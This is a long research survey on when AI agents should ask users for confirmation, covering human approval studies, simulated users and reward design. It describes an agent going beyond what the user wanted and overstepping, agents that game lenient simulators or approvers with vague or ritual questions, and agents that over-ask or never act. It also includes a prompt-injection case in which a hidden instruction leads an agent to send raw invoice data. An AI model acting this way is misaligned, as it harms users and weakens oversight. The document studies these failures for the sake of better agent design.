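The simplest way to include consent in the formula is to add its value to the left side. In the running example, if being asked is worth more than 1.294 to the user, the agent should ask even when a mistake would do no harm. A strict rule such as Tang and colleagues' has a similar effect. Neither makes the answer more informative, though, so how much protection the question gives still depends on the user's detection rate. An agent trained under such a rule with a simulator that always agrees would learn to ask, receive a yes and carry out the action even when it was wrong.

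*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) has a robot maximize people's ability to achieve whatever goals they may have. In one example, the robot asks a person to choose between A and B, then asks them to confirm the choice a set number of times. It acts if all the answers agree and starts over if they don't. When each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the person slightly prefers quicker results, the best policy is to ask for confirmation once. By the paper's formula, the person's chance of getting what they want, discounted for delay, is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two. So even under an objective centred on human control, it is best to limit the number of questions, and in this example the questions help by catching the person's own errors.

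### Why the approval rate says little

The approval rate is the share of all confirmation requests that the user answers with yes. In the terms of the formula,

approval rate = 1 − q·d − (1 − q)·f

This is one equation with three unknowns, so very different users can produce the same approval rate. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a user who catches every error and never refuses a right action will approve 98% of requests. A user who catches only 5% of errors and refuses 3% of right actions will approve 97%. The asking threshold is 50 for the first user and 1,294 for the second. A user who ignores the request and objects at random 3% of the time will also approve 97%.

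The approval rate also depends on the agent. If the agent's error rate rose from 2% to 20%, the flawless judge's approval rate would fall from 98% to 80%. To find out whether a simulated user rewards sensible questions, a developer therefore has to show it proposals known to be right or wrong and measure d and f separately.

### How carefully people say yes

In Anthropic's Claude Code figures, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. People may read plans more carefully, plans may need changing more often, or rejecting a plan may just be a convenient way to ask for a revision. The rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put approval of prompts at 93% and described users who stop paying close attention after many prompts.

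Anthropic commissioned a study, published in August 2026, to measure directly how often people catch a dangerous command. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers stopped only six that it would have let through.

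These results may not reflect how people behave at work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the results when it announced that the automated check would become the default.

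The automated check did slightly worse on mistakes from real work. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

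Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that approval often fails as a safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do to the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains. The reports don't show how often users catch errors, because they leave out the errors that users caught.

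#### What the request tells the user

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the wording and contents of a request matter. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

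Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a short description of the action, they stopped 45% of the unsafe requests and refused 8% of the legitimate ones. Another group saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and a sentence describing its combined effect with the earlier steps. They stopped 76% of unsafe requests but also refused 14% of legitimate ones. Most of the improvement in detection came from giving people more information. People who saw the same facts in a plain log stopped 68% of unsafe requests, and the difference between 68% and 76% could have been chance.

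With the values of q, V and c used above, the fuller request lowers the asking threshold from about 202 to 157. But it also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. If the cost of asking doubled as well, the threshold would be about 223, and asking the better-informed user would be slightly less worthwhile than asking the less-informed one.

#### Asking every time, or setting rules in advance

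*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of handling permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or refuse each action. For the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

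The group that judged every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, compared with 54% under automated review and 40% under standing rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, standing rules were reliably worse than judging every action, but not than automated review. The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary one, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

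Approving an excessive action was not always a mistake, though. Participants who judged every action let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight 88% of the time, presumably because many thought the call was helpful. The study involved no real money or data, and participants in the third group saw prompts only for actions their own rules had referred to them. Yan therefore cannot say why they approved more.

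The table compares the people in these studies, keeping q = 0.02, V = 10 and c = 1. Anthropic's study didn't measure false refusals, so the table uses an assumed rate of 3%, which is about the highest possible with 97% approval.

| Reviewers | Wrong actions among those proposed | d | f | Asking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, all sessions (Anthropic) | One per session | 0.136 | 0.03 (assumed) | 476 |
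| Paid testers, after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | One per session | 0.05 | 0.03 (assumed) | 1,294 |
| Volunteers, short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 of 12 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 202 |
| Volunteers, combined effect explained (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 of 12 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 157 |
| Non-specialists judging every action (Yan) | 7 of 18 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 132 |

People caught a much larger share of wrong proposals in the studies where wrong proposals were common. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the higher error rate was the cause, but people may well check less carefully when errors are rare. A developer who copied detection rates from a test in which half the requests were unsafe would probably make the simulated user too vigilant for an agent that is right 98% of the time.

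### Simulators that separate the decision from the wording

In τ-bench, the language model that plays the customer decides on an answer and writes it in the same step, so a developer can't set the detection rate directly and has to infer each decision from the text. Two newer environments make the decision explicit. Both are for evaluation, and neither work included training an agent in them.

#### Proactivity-Gym

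*Foundations of Proactive Agents* introduces Proactivity-Gym, which has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days. When the agent asks for approval, a state machine (a program that follows fixed rules and tracks what has happened) approves, declines or defers the request. Its decision depends on the listed actions, the simulated time, the user's persona, earlier decisions and the current level of trust. A language model, Qwen 3.8-27B, then phrases the reply in the user's style. The environment checks later actions against the recorded decision, so a carelessly worded reply can't grant extra permission.

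The three personas differ in how much they delegate. In a scenario about buying a computer monitor, the "Reviewer" wants to approve both the saved purchase plan and the order. The "Planner" lets the agent save the plan but not place the order, and the "Operator" also permits the specified £160 purchase. All three require the agent to ask before it submits a claim for a replacement or a price adjustment. An agent that always asks or never asks will therefore fit some personas badly. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, matched the persona's preferred degree of independence 52% of the time.

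This design avoids some of the errors of a freely prompted customer, since persuasive wording and long conversations don't change the state machine's rules. The simulator also refuses permission for any action it doesn't recognize, which is safer than AppWorld-UL's "Please decide it yourself" but could lead it to wrongly refuse sensible actions that the scenario's writers didn't foresee. Because its rules are fixed, it wouldn't reproduce a fall in vigilance like the one in Anthropic's study unless its designers added one.

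#### The Proactive Agent Research Environment

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone user and an assistant that watches for chances to help. The assistant can read freely, but has to propose a task and wait for approval before it changes anything. While a proposal is pending, the simulated user has one tool for accepting it and another for rejecting it. It is instructed to be strict and to reject proposals that are vague, misread the user's intent or need capabilities the apps lack. The tools make its decisions easy to count, but those decisions still come from a language model.

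The user can also delay the decision to look for more information, for instance by opening an email after seeing only the notification. With GPT-5-mini as the user and Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the assistant, the user accepted 72% of proposals directly, rejected 8% and looked for more information after 18%. The remaining 2% reached the ten-turn limit. Few of the simulated users described so far can check the facts themselves before answering, although a careful person often would.

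Acceptance rates depended heavily on which model played the user, despite the instruction to be strict. Across four assistants on a set of 50 scenarios, Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the user accepted between 24% and 50% of proposals, while Qwen 3 4B, a much smaller model, accepted between 75% and 80%. When Qwen 3 4B was the assistant, the Claude user accepted 24% of its proposals and the Qwen user accepted 76%, but the assistant completed slightly more tasks with the Claude user (13.5% against 11.5%).

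Nathani and colleagues suggest using acceptance and task success as training rewards in future work. Their formal model gives 1 for an accepted proposal and -1 for a rejected one. With a lenient user, this scoring would reward the assistant for proposing almost anything. Tang and colleagues warn that rewarding acceptance favours the moments when people are most likely to agree, which may not be when they most need help. An agent that stays silent also gets no reply, so it can't learn from acceptance whether it should have spoken up.

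## What a question costs: patience, turn limits and budgets

A language model that plays a customer doesn't get tired. Unless developers make it impatient or penalize the agent for asking, c, the cost of a question in the comparison between asking and acting, is zero in training. Developers can raise c in several ways, which don't all teach the same habits.

### Early spoken dialogue systems

The problem is older than language models. Telephone systems of the 1990s often misheard callers, so their designers had to decide when a system should check what it had heard. *A Stochastic Model of Human-Machine Interaction for Learning Dialog Strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) treats a dialogue as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some state (here, the facts it has collected so far) and chooses an action, which has a cost. The total cost is a weighted sum of terms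 such as the number of exchanges, errors and facts still missing at the end.

In their simplest example, a system needs a day and a month. It can ask for the whole date at once, or ask for each part separately, which takes one more exchange but leads to fewer recognition errors. Let W be the cost of an exchange, E the cost of an error, and p₁ and p₂ the chances of mishearing each part with the single question and with separate questions. The extra question is worthwhile when

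2·(p₁ − p₂)·E > W

This is an early form of the asking threshold, which weighs the errors a question prevents against the burden of asking it. For the larger task of providing flight information, Levin and colleagues estimated a simulated user's behavior from recorded dialogues and trained the system against it with reinforcement learning. The system learned a strategy similar to one that several research groups had designed by hand.

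*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a telephone system that suggested things to do in New Jersey and learned when to ask callers for confirmation. Each state recorded, among other things, which fact the system was collecting (activity, place or time), the speech recognizer's confidence, and how often the system had already asked. In 42 of the 62 states, the system had two options. After hearing an activity, for example, it could ask the caller to confirm it or move on. The reward was 1 if the system ended up searching for exactly what the caller wanted and −1 otherwise. Singh and colleagues collected 311 calls from 54 people while the system chose at random, computed the best policy from those calls, and tested it on 124 calls from 21 other people. The success rate rose from 52% to 64%, a difference just short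 of conventional statistical significance.

NJFun's reward included no penalty for asking questions, but the system learned from real callers, and each extra exchange risked a recognition error or a hang-up. A simulated user that always understands and never leaves removes both risks.

### How patience changes the asking threshold

In the earlier example, the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a right action is worth 10, and the user catches every error but refuses 3% of right actions. If asking carries no penalty, the agent should ask when the penalty for a mistake is more than about 15. The threshold is above zero because the user refuses some right actions when asked.

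**A fixed penalty** is the simplest model. A penalty of 1 per question gives the earlier threshold of 65, and each further point raises the threshold by 50. The penalty has to suit the scale of the reward, and it is easy to set wrongly. If a rollout scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, catching errors that occur 2% of the time adds at most 0.02 to the expected reward per question. A penalty as small as 0.05 would therefore make asking reduce the expected reward, even with a perfect user.

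**A turn limit, a user who may leave, and a discount on later success** have the same effect on a single decision. In each case the agent may not collect the full value of the answer. If s is the chance that the task survives the question, and a user who leaves gets neither the benefit nor the harm of the action, then

value of asking = s·[(1 − q)·(1 − f)·V − q·(1 − d)·L] − c

Multiplying later rewards by 0.95 per turn has the same effect as a 5% chance each turn that the user leaves. If questions carry no other penalty, either one raises the threshold from 15 to 38.

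Discounts, user patience and turn limits penalize questions differently as a conversation goes on. A discount reduces the reward by the same proportion at every turn, while a user who is losing patience becomes more likely to leave. A turn limit has no effect until the conversation approaches it, when one more question can make the agent fail the whole task. An agent trained under a limit such as Zhao and colleagues' 30 turns may learn to ask freely at the start and hurry at the end. That is bad for confirmation, because consequential actions tend to come late, after the agent has looked everything up.

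If the user deflects a question with "you decide" and the agent goes ahead, the result is the same as if the agent hadn't asked. So when questions carry no penalty, deflections leave the threshold at 15. With a penalty of 1, a user who deflects 10% of the time raises it only from 65 to 70, whereas one who leaves 10% of the time raises it to 112. The environment's designer has to decide whether an impatient user's silence cancels or permits the action, and this choice can matter more than how often the user falls silent.

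**A hard budget** gives an agent a reason to save questions even when the reward doesn't penalize asking, because each question it asks leaves one fewer for later. Suppose an agent has one question left and two risky actions ahead. It is about to change a seat, with a 2% chance of being wrong and a loss of 100 if it is. Later it will cancel a non-refundable ticket, with a 5% chance of being wrong and a loss of 400. After subtracting the expected loss from false refusals, asking about the seat is worth 1.7 and asking about the ticket is worth 19.7. The agent should change the seat without asking, unless a mistake there would lose more than about 1,000.

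How large a risk must be to justify a question depends on what the agent expects to happen later. If the ticket cancellation came up in only 30% of conversations, the threshold for asking about the seat would be about 310. With two questions left, it would be 15 again. At the last risky action, the agent has no other use for a remaining question, so it should ask even about a modest risk. An agent can learn to ration its questions this way only if it can tell roughly how many it has left and which risks are still to come.

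| Model of patience | Setting | Asking threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions are free | 15 |
| Fixed penalty | 1 per question | 65 |
| Turn limit, leaving user or discount | 5% lost per question | 38 |
| Turn limit, leaving user or discount | 10% lost per question | 62 |
| Deflecting user | 10% of questions, and the agent then goes ahead | 15 |
| Hard budget | One question left, with the ticket still to cancel | 1,000 |

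### Training with patient and impatient users

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained the same assistant against two simulated users that differed only in patience. The experiment is about clarifying questions. The assistant writes a description from which another model generates an image, so it takes no action that needs approval and can do no lasting damage.

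Each task starts from a detailed description of a photograph. A language model splits the description into details, hides between 1 and 15 of them, and turns the rest into a short request. One request mentions a yellow caution sign but leaves out the horse and buggy painted on it. The assistant, an 8-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated user who has the full description, then writes its own description. Its reward is the share of the hidden details that it includes.

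In training, the assistant could ask as many questions as there were hidden details. The patient user answered all of them. The impatient user stopped at a random point and asked for the image, after answering about two thirds of the questions on average. The reward didn't penalize questions, so impatience affected it only because the assistant got fewer answers. M R and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each task and kept the impatient user's patience the same across them. Otherwise, an attempt could have scored higher than the others just because its user was more patient.

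They then tested both trained assistants and the untrained model on 78 new descriptions, with each kind of user. In the fixed condition, the assistant kept asking until it had used one question per hidden detail or the user stopped. In the open condition, it decided when to stop and could ask up to twice as many questions. The table shows the share of hidden details recovered.

| Assistant | No questions | Fixed, patient user | Fixed, impatient user | Open, patient user | Open, impatient user |
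|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15% | 28% | 28% | 12% | 13% |
| Trained with the patient user | 14% | 78% | 69% | 70% | 62% |
| Trained with the impatient user | 18% | 76% | 66% | 63% | 58% |

Training made little difference when the assistants couldn't ask anything, so most of the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. M R and colleagues had expected that an assistant trained with an impatient user might learn to ask its most valuable questions first. They found no sign of an advantage, and with impatient users it recovered slightly less than an assistant trained with a patient user. One possible reason is that a user who leaves early gives the assistant fewer answers to learn from.

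The assistants differed most clearly in when they stopped asking questions. With a patient user in the open condition, the patient-trained assistant asked about 6.7 questions on average and the impatient-trained one about 3.8, compared with 8.6 in the fixed condition. Neither had practised stopping, because they didn't control the number of questions in training. The early stopping seems to be a side effect of training on the questions themselves, and it happened even though the user was willing to continue. There was only one training run for each kind of user, so the gap between the two assistants could partly be chance.

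#### Longer questions

Training also made the questions longer, by 22 to 37 words each in the fixed condition. A limit on the number of questions gives an assistant a reason to fit more into each one. The simulated user had instructions to reveal one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions, and M R and colleagues audited 667 of its answers to each trained assistant to check whether the assistants were exploiting it with broad questions.

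The audit found that only 1% to 3% of the details revealed were ones the assistant hadn't asked about. But 31% of the answers to the patient-trained assistant contained two or more hidden details, and in about four fifths of cases the assistant had asked about a detail only by topic, for example by naming an object but not the property. M R and colleagues conclude that the assistants largely earned their score by asking. That seems right, but the simulated user often broke its one-detail rule, and training favoured questions that got it to do so. The auditor was the same model as the simulated user, so it may overlook some of the same things.

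#### Real people's patience

In one study, 76 people tried to recreate a photograph and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. They answered 2.8 questions per image with the patient-trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained model. With the patient-trained assistant, the generated images improved on the initial request by nearly twice as much, measured by similarity to the photograph, and each round took 440 seconds instead of 534. However, its conversations contained more words (267 against 195), a burden that a penalty per question would have missed.

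People also stopped sooner when the questions were better. The simulated impatient user could not react this way because its patience was sampled before the conversation began. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and that future simulators should make patience depend on what the user still has to say. They didn't test the assistant trained with the impatient simulated user on people.

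Some of this probably applies to confirmation too. An agent with few chances to ask could pack several actions into one request ("Shall I cancel the hotel, rebook the flight and charge your card?"), which uses fewer questions but makes each error harder to spot. Early stopping is also a concern, because an agent trained with impatient users might skip a confirmation that a patient user would have welcomed. The gains in recovered details are less likely to carry over, because a good clarifying question can bring in several new facts, while the agent learns from a "yes" only that the user didn't object.

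The experiment also treats an impatient user as someone who wants the result immediately. That is harmless when the result is a picture, but if the next step were a bank transfer, the same rule would teach an agent to make the transfer when its user stopped replying.

### A price list for questions and proposals

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, built a benchmark, Drift-Bench++, in which patience is a budget that the agent spends. The user's first message leaves something out or gets something wrong, and the user's goal can change during the conversation without an announcement. The default user starts with 10 points of patience. The agent's actions cost:

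| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Asking a question | 2 |
| Proposing a solution that the user rejects | 4 |
| Sending a malformed message | 1 |
| Acting in the environment | 0 |

A proposal that the user accepts uses none of the budget and ends the task. If the agent tries to ask a question that would exceed its remaining budget, the program doesn't pass the question on, and the agent has to submit its best answer. It also has to do so when the budget runs out or the conversation reaches 40 turns, and a forced answer can still succeed.

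An agent loses no points for a correct proposal and 4 for a wrong one, so when it is more than 50% sure, it expects to lose fewer points by proposing than the 2 it would lose by asking a question. Questions can also reduce the number of solutions it can submit. Starting with 10 points, an agent that asks at most one question can submit three solutions, counting the forced one. After two or three questions it can submit two, and after four or five only one. The first, third and fifth questions therefore don't reduce the number of attempts. An agent trained with this scoring could learn to ask an odd number of questions, which has nothing to do with what users want.

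The cost of 0 for acting is more worrying for confirmation. Zhang and colleagues chose it because actions in the environment don't directly take up the user's time. But in the retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench, those actions include changes to the customer's orders and bookings. An agent incurs a cost of 2 for asking before such a change and none for making it. When the customer's goal shifts, the agent can also succeed after making an unwanted change, provided it makes the required ones as well. Used as a training signal, this scoring would favour acting before asking.

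The proposals are closer to confirmation requests, because the user can reject them. The program checks each proposal against the user's current goal, so the simulated user, unlike the people in the permission studies, catches every error that the check can detect.

The users also differ in temperament. The "Avoidant" user starts with 8 points and withholds half of the answers it could give, but each question uses up points either way. If the agent asks about the same thing twice in a row, the program forces an answer, so getting a detail takes 3 points on average. This rule keeps the tasks solvable, but in training it would reward the agent for pestering users who don't answer.

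In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent and the default user, allowing free-form questions raised the success rate from 49.9% to 67.6% in retail and from 46.6% to 55.3% in airline. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it rose only from 52.5% to 54.8%. Without questions, the WebShop agent still used an average of 5.5 of its 10 points, presumably on rejected proposals, so banning questions didn't spare the user much. Zhang and colleagues did not train agents on the ledger. They varied patience only together with other traits, such as how much the user reveals, so their results don't isolate the effect of the budget.

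### How many times to confirm

Patience also limits how many times a confirmation request is worth repeating. In the example from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a robot asks a person to choose between A and B, and one confirmation is best. The general result shows how the best number of confirmations depends on the person.

Let ε be the chance that the person gives the wrong answer on any one occasion, and k the number of answers the robot requires, including the original choice. All k are right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ and all are wrong with probability εᵏ, so the answers disagree, and the robot has to start over, with probability

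r = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ

Patience is a discount γ, the factor by which the goal loses value with each answer. After adding up the chances of success in the first round, the second and so on, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is

γᵏ·(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ·r)

Each extra confirmation makes a mistake less likely to get through, but it adds delay and gives the person another chance to contradict a correct choice. With ε at 10%, the best number of confirmations under the formula is zero for an impatient person (γ = 0.9), one at γ = 0.99 and two at γ = 0.999.

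More frequent user errors justify more confirmations only up to a point. At γ = 0.99, the best number of confirmations is zero when the user errs 1% of the time, one at 10% and two at 30%. At 50% it is zero again, because the answers are no better than coin tosses.

The result covers only the person's mistakes, because it assumes that the robot always understands the command and carries it out correctly. It also assumes that each answer is an independent draw. Someone who clicks "yes" out of habit will probably do so again a moment later, so a second confirmation would catch fewer errors than the formula implies. An agent that learned to confirm twice by training with a simulated user whose errors were independent would overrate the second check.

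### Checking during a long task

Not asking becomes riskier as an agent takes more steps in a row, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, the agent will get five steps in a row right 77% of the time, and ten only 60% of the time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) modelled when to stop such an agent so the user can check its work.

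Researchers first watched eight people supervise three commercial or open-source agents on tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. Seven disliked checking only at the end. One said that if they had to check every step, they would rather do the task themselves. Most participants looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work.

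The model treats this routine as a scheduling problem. Each check takes time. If the check reveals an error, the user also has to inspect the steps since the last approved point, and the agent has to repeat the work from the first mistake onward. More frequent checks take more time but leave fewer steps to inspect and redo after an error. The program works backward from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time. It can use a different accuracy for each step, so it doesn't have to space the checks evenly.

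Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. This is direct evidence that people can welcome more frequent questions when these save them work later. The comparison doesn't show that the model's schedule was responsible, since evenly spaced checks might have done as well. The agent also made mistakes chosen from real failures, and checks would save less time with a more accurate agent.

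Two of the model's assumptions limit its use for confirmation requests. One is that the user notices any error at a checkpoint, although participants in the first study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The other is that the agent can redo a wrong step, so the model measures every loss in time. The user checks work after the agent has done it, which is too late if the agent has sent an email or cancelled a non-refundable ticket. For those steps, the user would have to check before the agent acts, and the model would have to count harm that redoing the step can't repair.

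## How agents learn empty questions or learn to avoid deciding

An agent in training adapts to its simulated user's faults as readily as to its strengths. It will ask vague questions if the simulated user gives useful answers to them, and it has no reason to make its approval requests informative if the user approves every one. Researchers have seen some of these habits form in training, while others are inferences from how the rewards work.

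| Habit | Property of the simulated user | What earns reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague questions | Answers "Anything else?" with the next part of its goal | Learning more about the goal | Observed in training, for clarifying questions |
| More questions | Gives better answers | A correct result, plus a rating for helpful questions | Observed in training, for clarifying questions |
| Ritual confirmation | Approves everything | A bonus for confirming | Inferred |
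| Never asking | Has nothing to add, deflects, or refuses correct actions | The right final state | Inferred |
| Never acting | Often wants something the policy forbids | An unchanged database | The scoring flaw is demonstrated, the habit inferred |
| Working on the approver | Can't see what the agent did | The user's approval | Observed in training, for ratings of the agent's messages |

### Vague questions

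Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a "clarifier", a small model that works alongside an agent in τ-bench. After a tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and either stays silent or asks the customer one question. The simulated user playing the customer knows the full goal but starts with a vague message. The agent doesn't change during training, so only the clarifier can learn new habits.

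The reward for a question is the amount by which the exchange makes the customer's true goal easier to predict:

R = average log-probability of the goal's tokens after the answer − the same average before the question

The clarifier's own model supplies both probabilities. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a gift card she hasn't mentioned. Staying silent earns 0. Asking how she wants to pay reveals the card's number and earns 0.65, meaning each token of the goal becomes nearly twice as probable on average.

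In preliminary runs, the simulated user had an ordinary, cooperative prompt. When asked a question such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", it revealed the next part of its goal, and the clarifier soon learned to ask vague questions repeatedly. These questions earned high rewards in training but failed in more complex scenarios, where the clarifier needed to ask about a particular constraint. Deng and colleagues give no figures for these runs, so the extent of the habit is unclear. The reward worked as intended, since the vague questions did bring out information, but the simulated user revealed that information too readily.

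To fix this, they wrote a stricter prompt for the simulated user in training. The stricter user answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and gives information only when it bears directly on the current step. If the clarifier outputs placeholder text from its instructions instead of a question, the simulated user replies, "Who are you talking to?"

The tests went back to the cooperative user. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

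| Clarifier | Questions per task | Retail tasks solved | Airline tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 14.3% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| Trained on information gain | 1.3 | 18.3% | 17.3% |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the answer only | 2.4 | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| Trained on another model's rating of each question | 2.9 | 18.3% | 8.0% |

The clarifier trained on information gain asked less than a third as many questions as the untrained one, even though the test user would still have answered vague questions. Success rose by only 3 percentage points, which is one or two of the 50 airline tasks. But this agent had little room to improve, since it solved only 18% of tasks on average when the customer gave every detail at the start. Stronger evidence is that average success rose with all five agents tested, from 23.6% to 27.3% overall. These results don't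 isolate the effect of the stricter prompt, because there are no results for a clarifier trained with the cooperative user.

Confirmation requests did badly under this reward. When the clarifier asked the customer to confirm that she still wanted the gray leather sneakers in size 10, she said yes and the clarifier earned −0.05, slightly less than it would have earned by staying silent. The low score seems right, since she had already answered the question. But the reward depends only on what the clarifier learns about the goal, so it would also undervalue a confirmation request that stopped the agent from doing something the customer hadn't asked for.

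The clarifier also runs too late to prevent such mistakes, because it acts only after tool calls. In one conversation, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600. The clarifier asked whether the limit applied to the upgrade or the whole trip, but the agent had already made the upgrade. The outcome looked correct, but the agent had acted without the explicit yes that the policy requires.

### More questions than the task needs

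Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to stop and question the user when it lacks information. In their mathematics tasks, the simulated user starts with an incomplete request, such as finding the largest value of x − y "given some equation". The model has to ask for the equation and can take up to five turns. All its questions are clarifying questions, and a wrong answer only loses the reward.

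When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simulated the user in training, the agent averaged 1.80 turns per problem and got 32.7% of the problems right. With the stronger GPT-4o-mini as the user, it averaged 2.27 turns and got 34.0% right, though on a test of 1,000 problems that 1.3-point gain could be chance. Chen, Jiang and colleagues attribute the extra turns to the stronger simulator's more informative answers, which make questions more worthwhile. If so, asking more is a sensible response to that simulator, and becomes over-asking only when the agent meets people who answer less fully.

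The reward also affected the number of questions. The full version multiplies an efficiency score, which falls with each turn, by a helpfulness score from GPT-4o-mini. When the reward used helpfulness alone, the average rose to 2.63 turns, the most of any version. Chen, Jiang and colleagues call this over-asking, although they also report higher accuracy, so whether 2.63 turns is too many depends on how much each question burdens the user. When the reward used efficiency alone, the model asked the fewest questions, but its accuracy fell to 25.1% because it answered before it had the information it needed.

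Even the full reward favors asking. If S is the basic score for a correct answer, H the helpfulness rating (from 0 to 1) and n the number of questions, then

reward for a correct answer after n questions = S + S·H·(5 − n)/4

A correct answer earns S if the agent asks no questions, and a wrong answer earns nothing. With H at 0.5, asking one question raises the reward for a correct answer to 1.5·S, and asking four still earns slightly more than asking none. The design is meant to encourage direct answers to clear requests, but it works only if the judge rates unnecessary questions as worthless.

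In a separate test on questions labeled as ambiguous or clear, the trained model asked for clarification on 49% of the ambiguous ones and 29% of the clear ones. GPT-4o did so on 15% and 4%, respectively. The reward may not be the cause of the extra requests for clarification, because the model had already been trained on 4,000 examples of reasoning interrupted by questions.

### How confirmation becomes a ritual

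A developer who wants an agent to confirm before it acts might simply add a bonus for doing so. With a simulated user that always agrees, asking never changes what happens. If b is the bonus and c is the cost of a question, asking beats acting whenever

b > c

The comparison no longer accounts for how likely the action is to be wrong or how much would be lost if it were. An agent trained this way is therefore likely to ask for confirmation equally often before trivial and irreversible changes.

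GRPO can give a tiny bonus a large effect because it divides by the spread of the rewards in a group. Suppose four attempts at a task all succeed, two of them include a confirmation request, and confirming earns a bonus of 0.05. The rewards are 1.05, 1.05, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.025 and a standard deviation of 0.025. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, as large as those that separated cancelling the right reservation from cancelling the wrong one in the earlier example. If one of the attempts without a confirmation request fails, the bonus has much less effect, and the advantages become roughly +0.6, +0.6, +0.5 and −1.7. So as the agent gets better at the task and more groups consist entirely of successes, the bonus accounts for more of what it learns.

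Because the simulated user always says yes, the agent also doesn't learn what to include in a confirmation request. "Shall I go ahead?" gets the same reward as a message that lists the flight and price and says the ticket is non-refundable. If the agent gets a bonus for each request, it can increase its reward by splitting one action into several requests for approval.

This account is an inference from the arithmetic, since no experiment described here has trained an agent with a confirmation bonus and a user that always agrees. But both conditions are ordinary. A scoring rule that requires the agent to get a yes before cancelling would act as such a bonus, and most simulated customers have no reason to refuse an action that matches their scenario. If real people stop reading confirmation requests because nearly all of them are routine, each confirmation could also become less useful.

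### Never asking

The same division by the spread discourages asking when questions carry a small penalty. If all four attempts succeed and the two with a question lose 0.05 each, those two get an advantage of −1. Any question that doesn't improve the result becomes less likely, and several kinds of simulated user make questions useless or harmful.

The simplest case is a fully specified task, where the agent has nothing to learn from asking a clarifying question. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) changes this in τ²-bench's airline tasks by cutting the opening message to something like "I need to cancel a booking", so the agent has to ask for the account details and reservation number. That gives the agent a reason to ask clarifying questions but not to ask for confirmation, because a customer with hidden details may still approve whatever the agent proposes.

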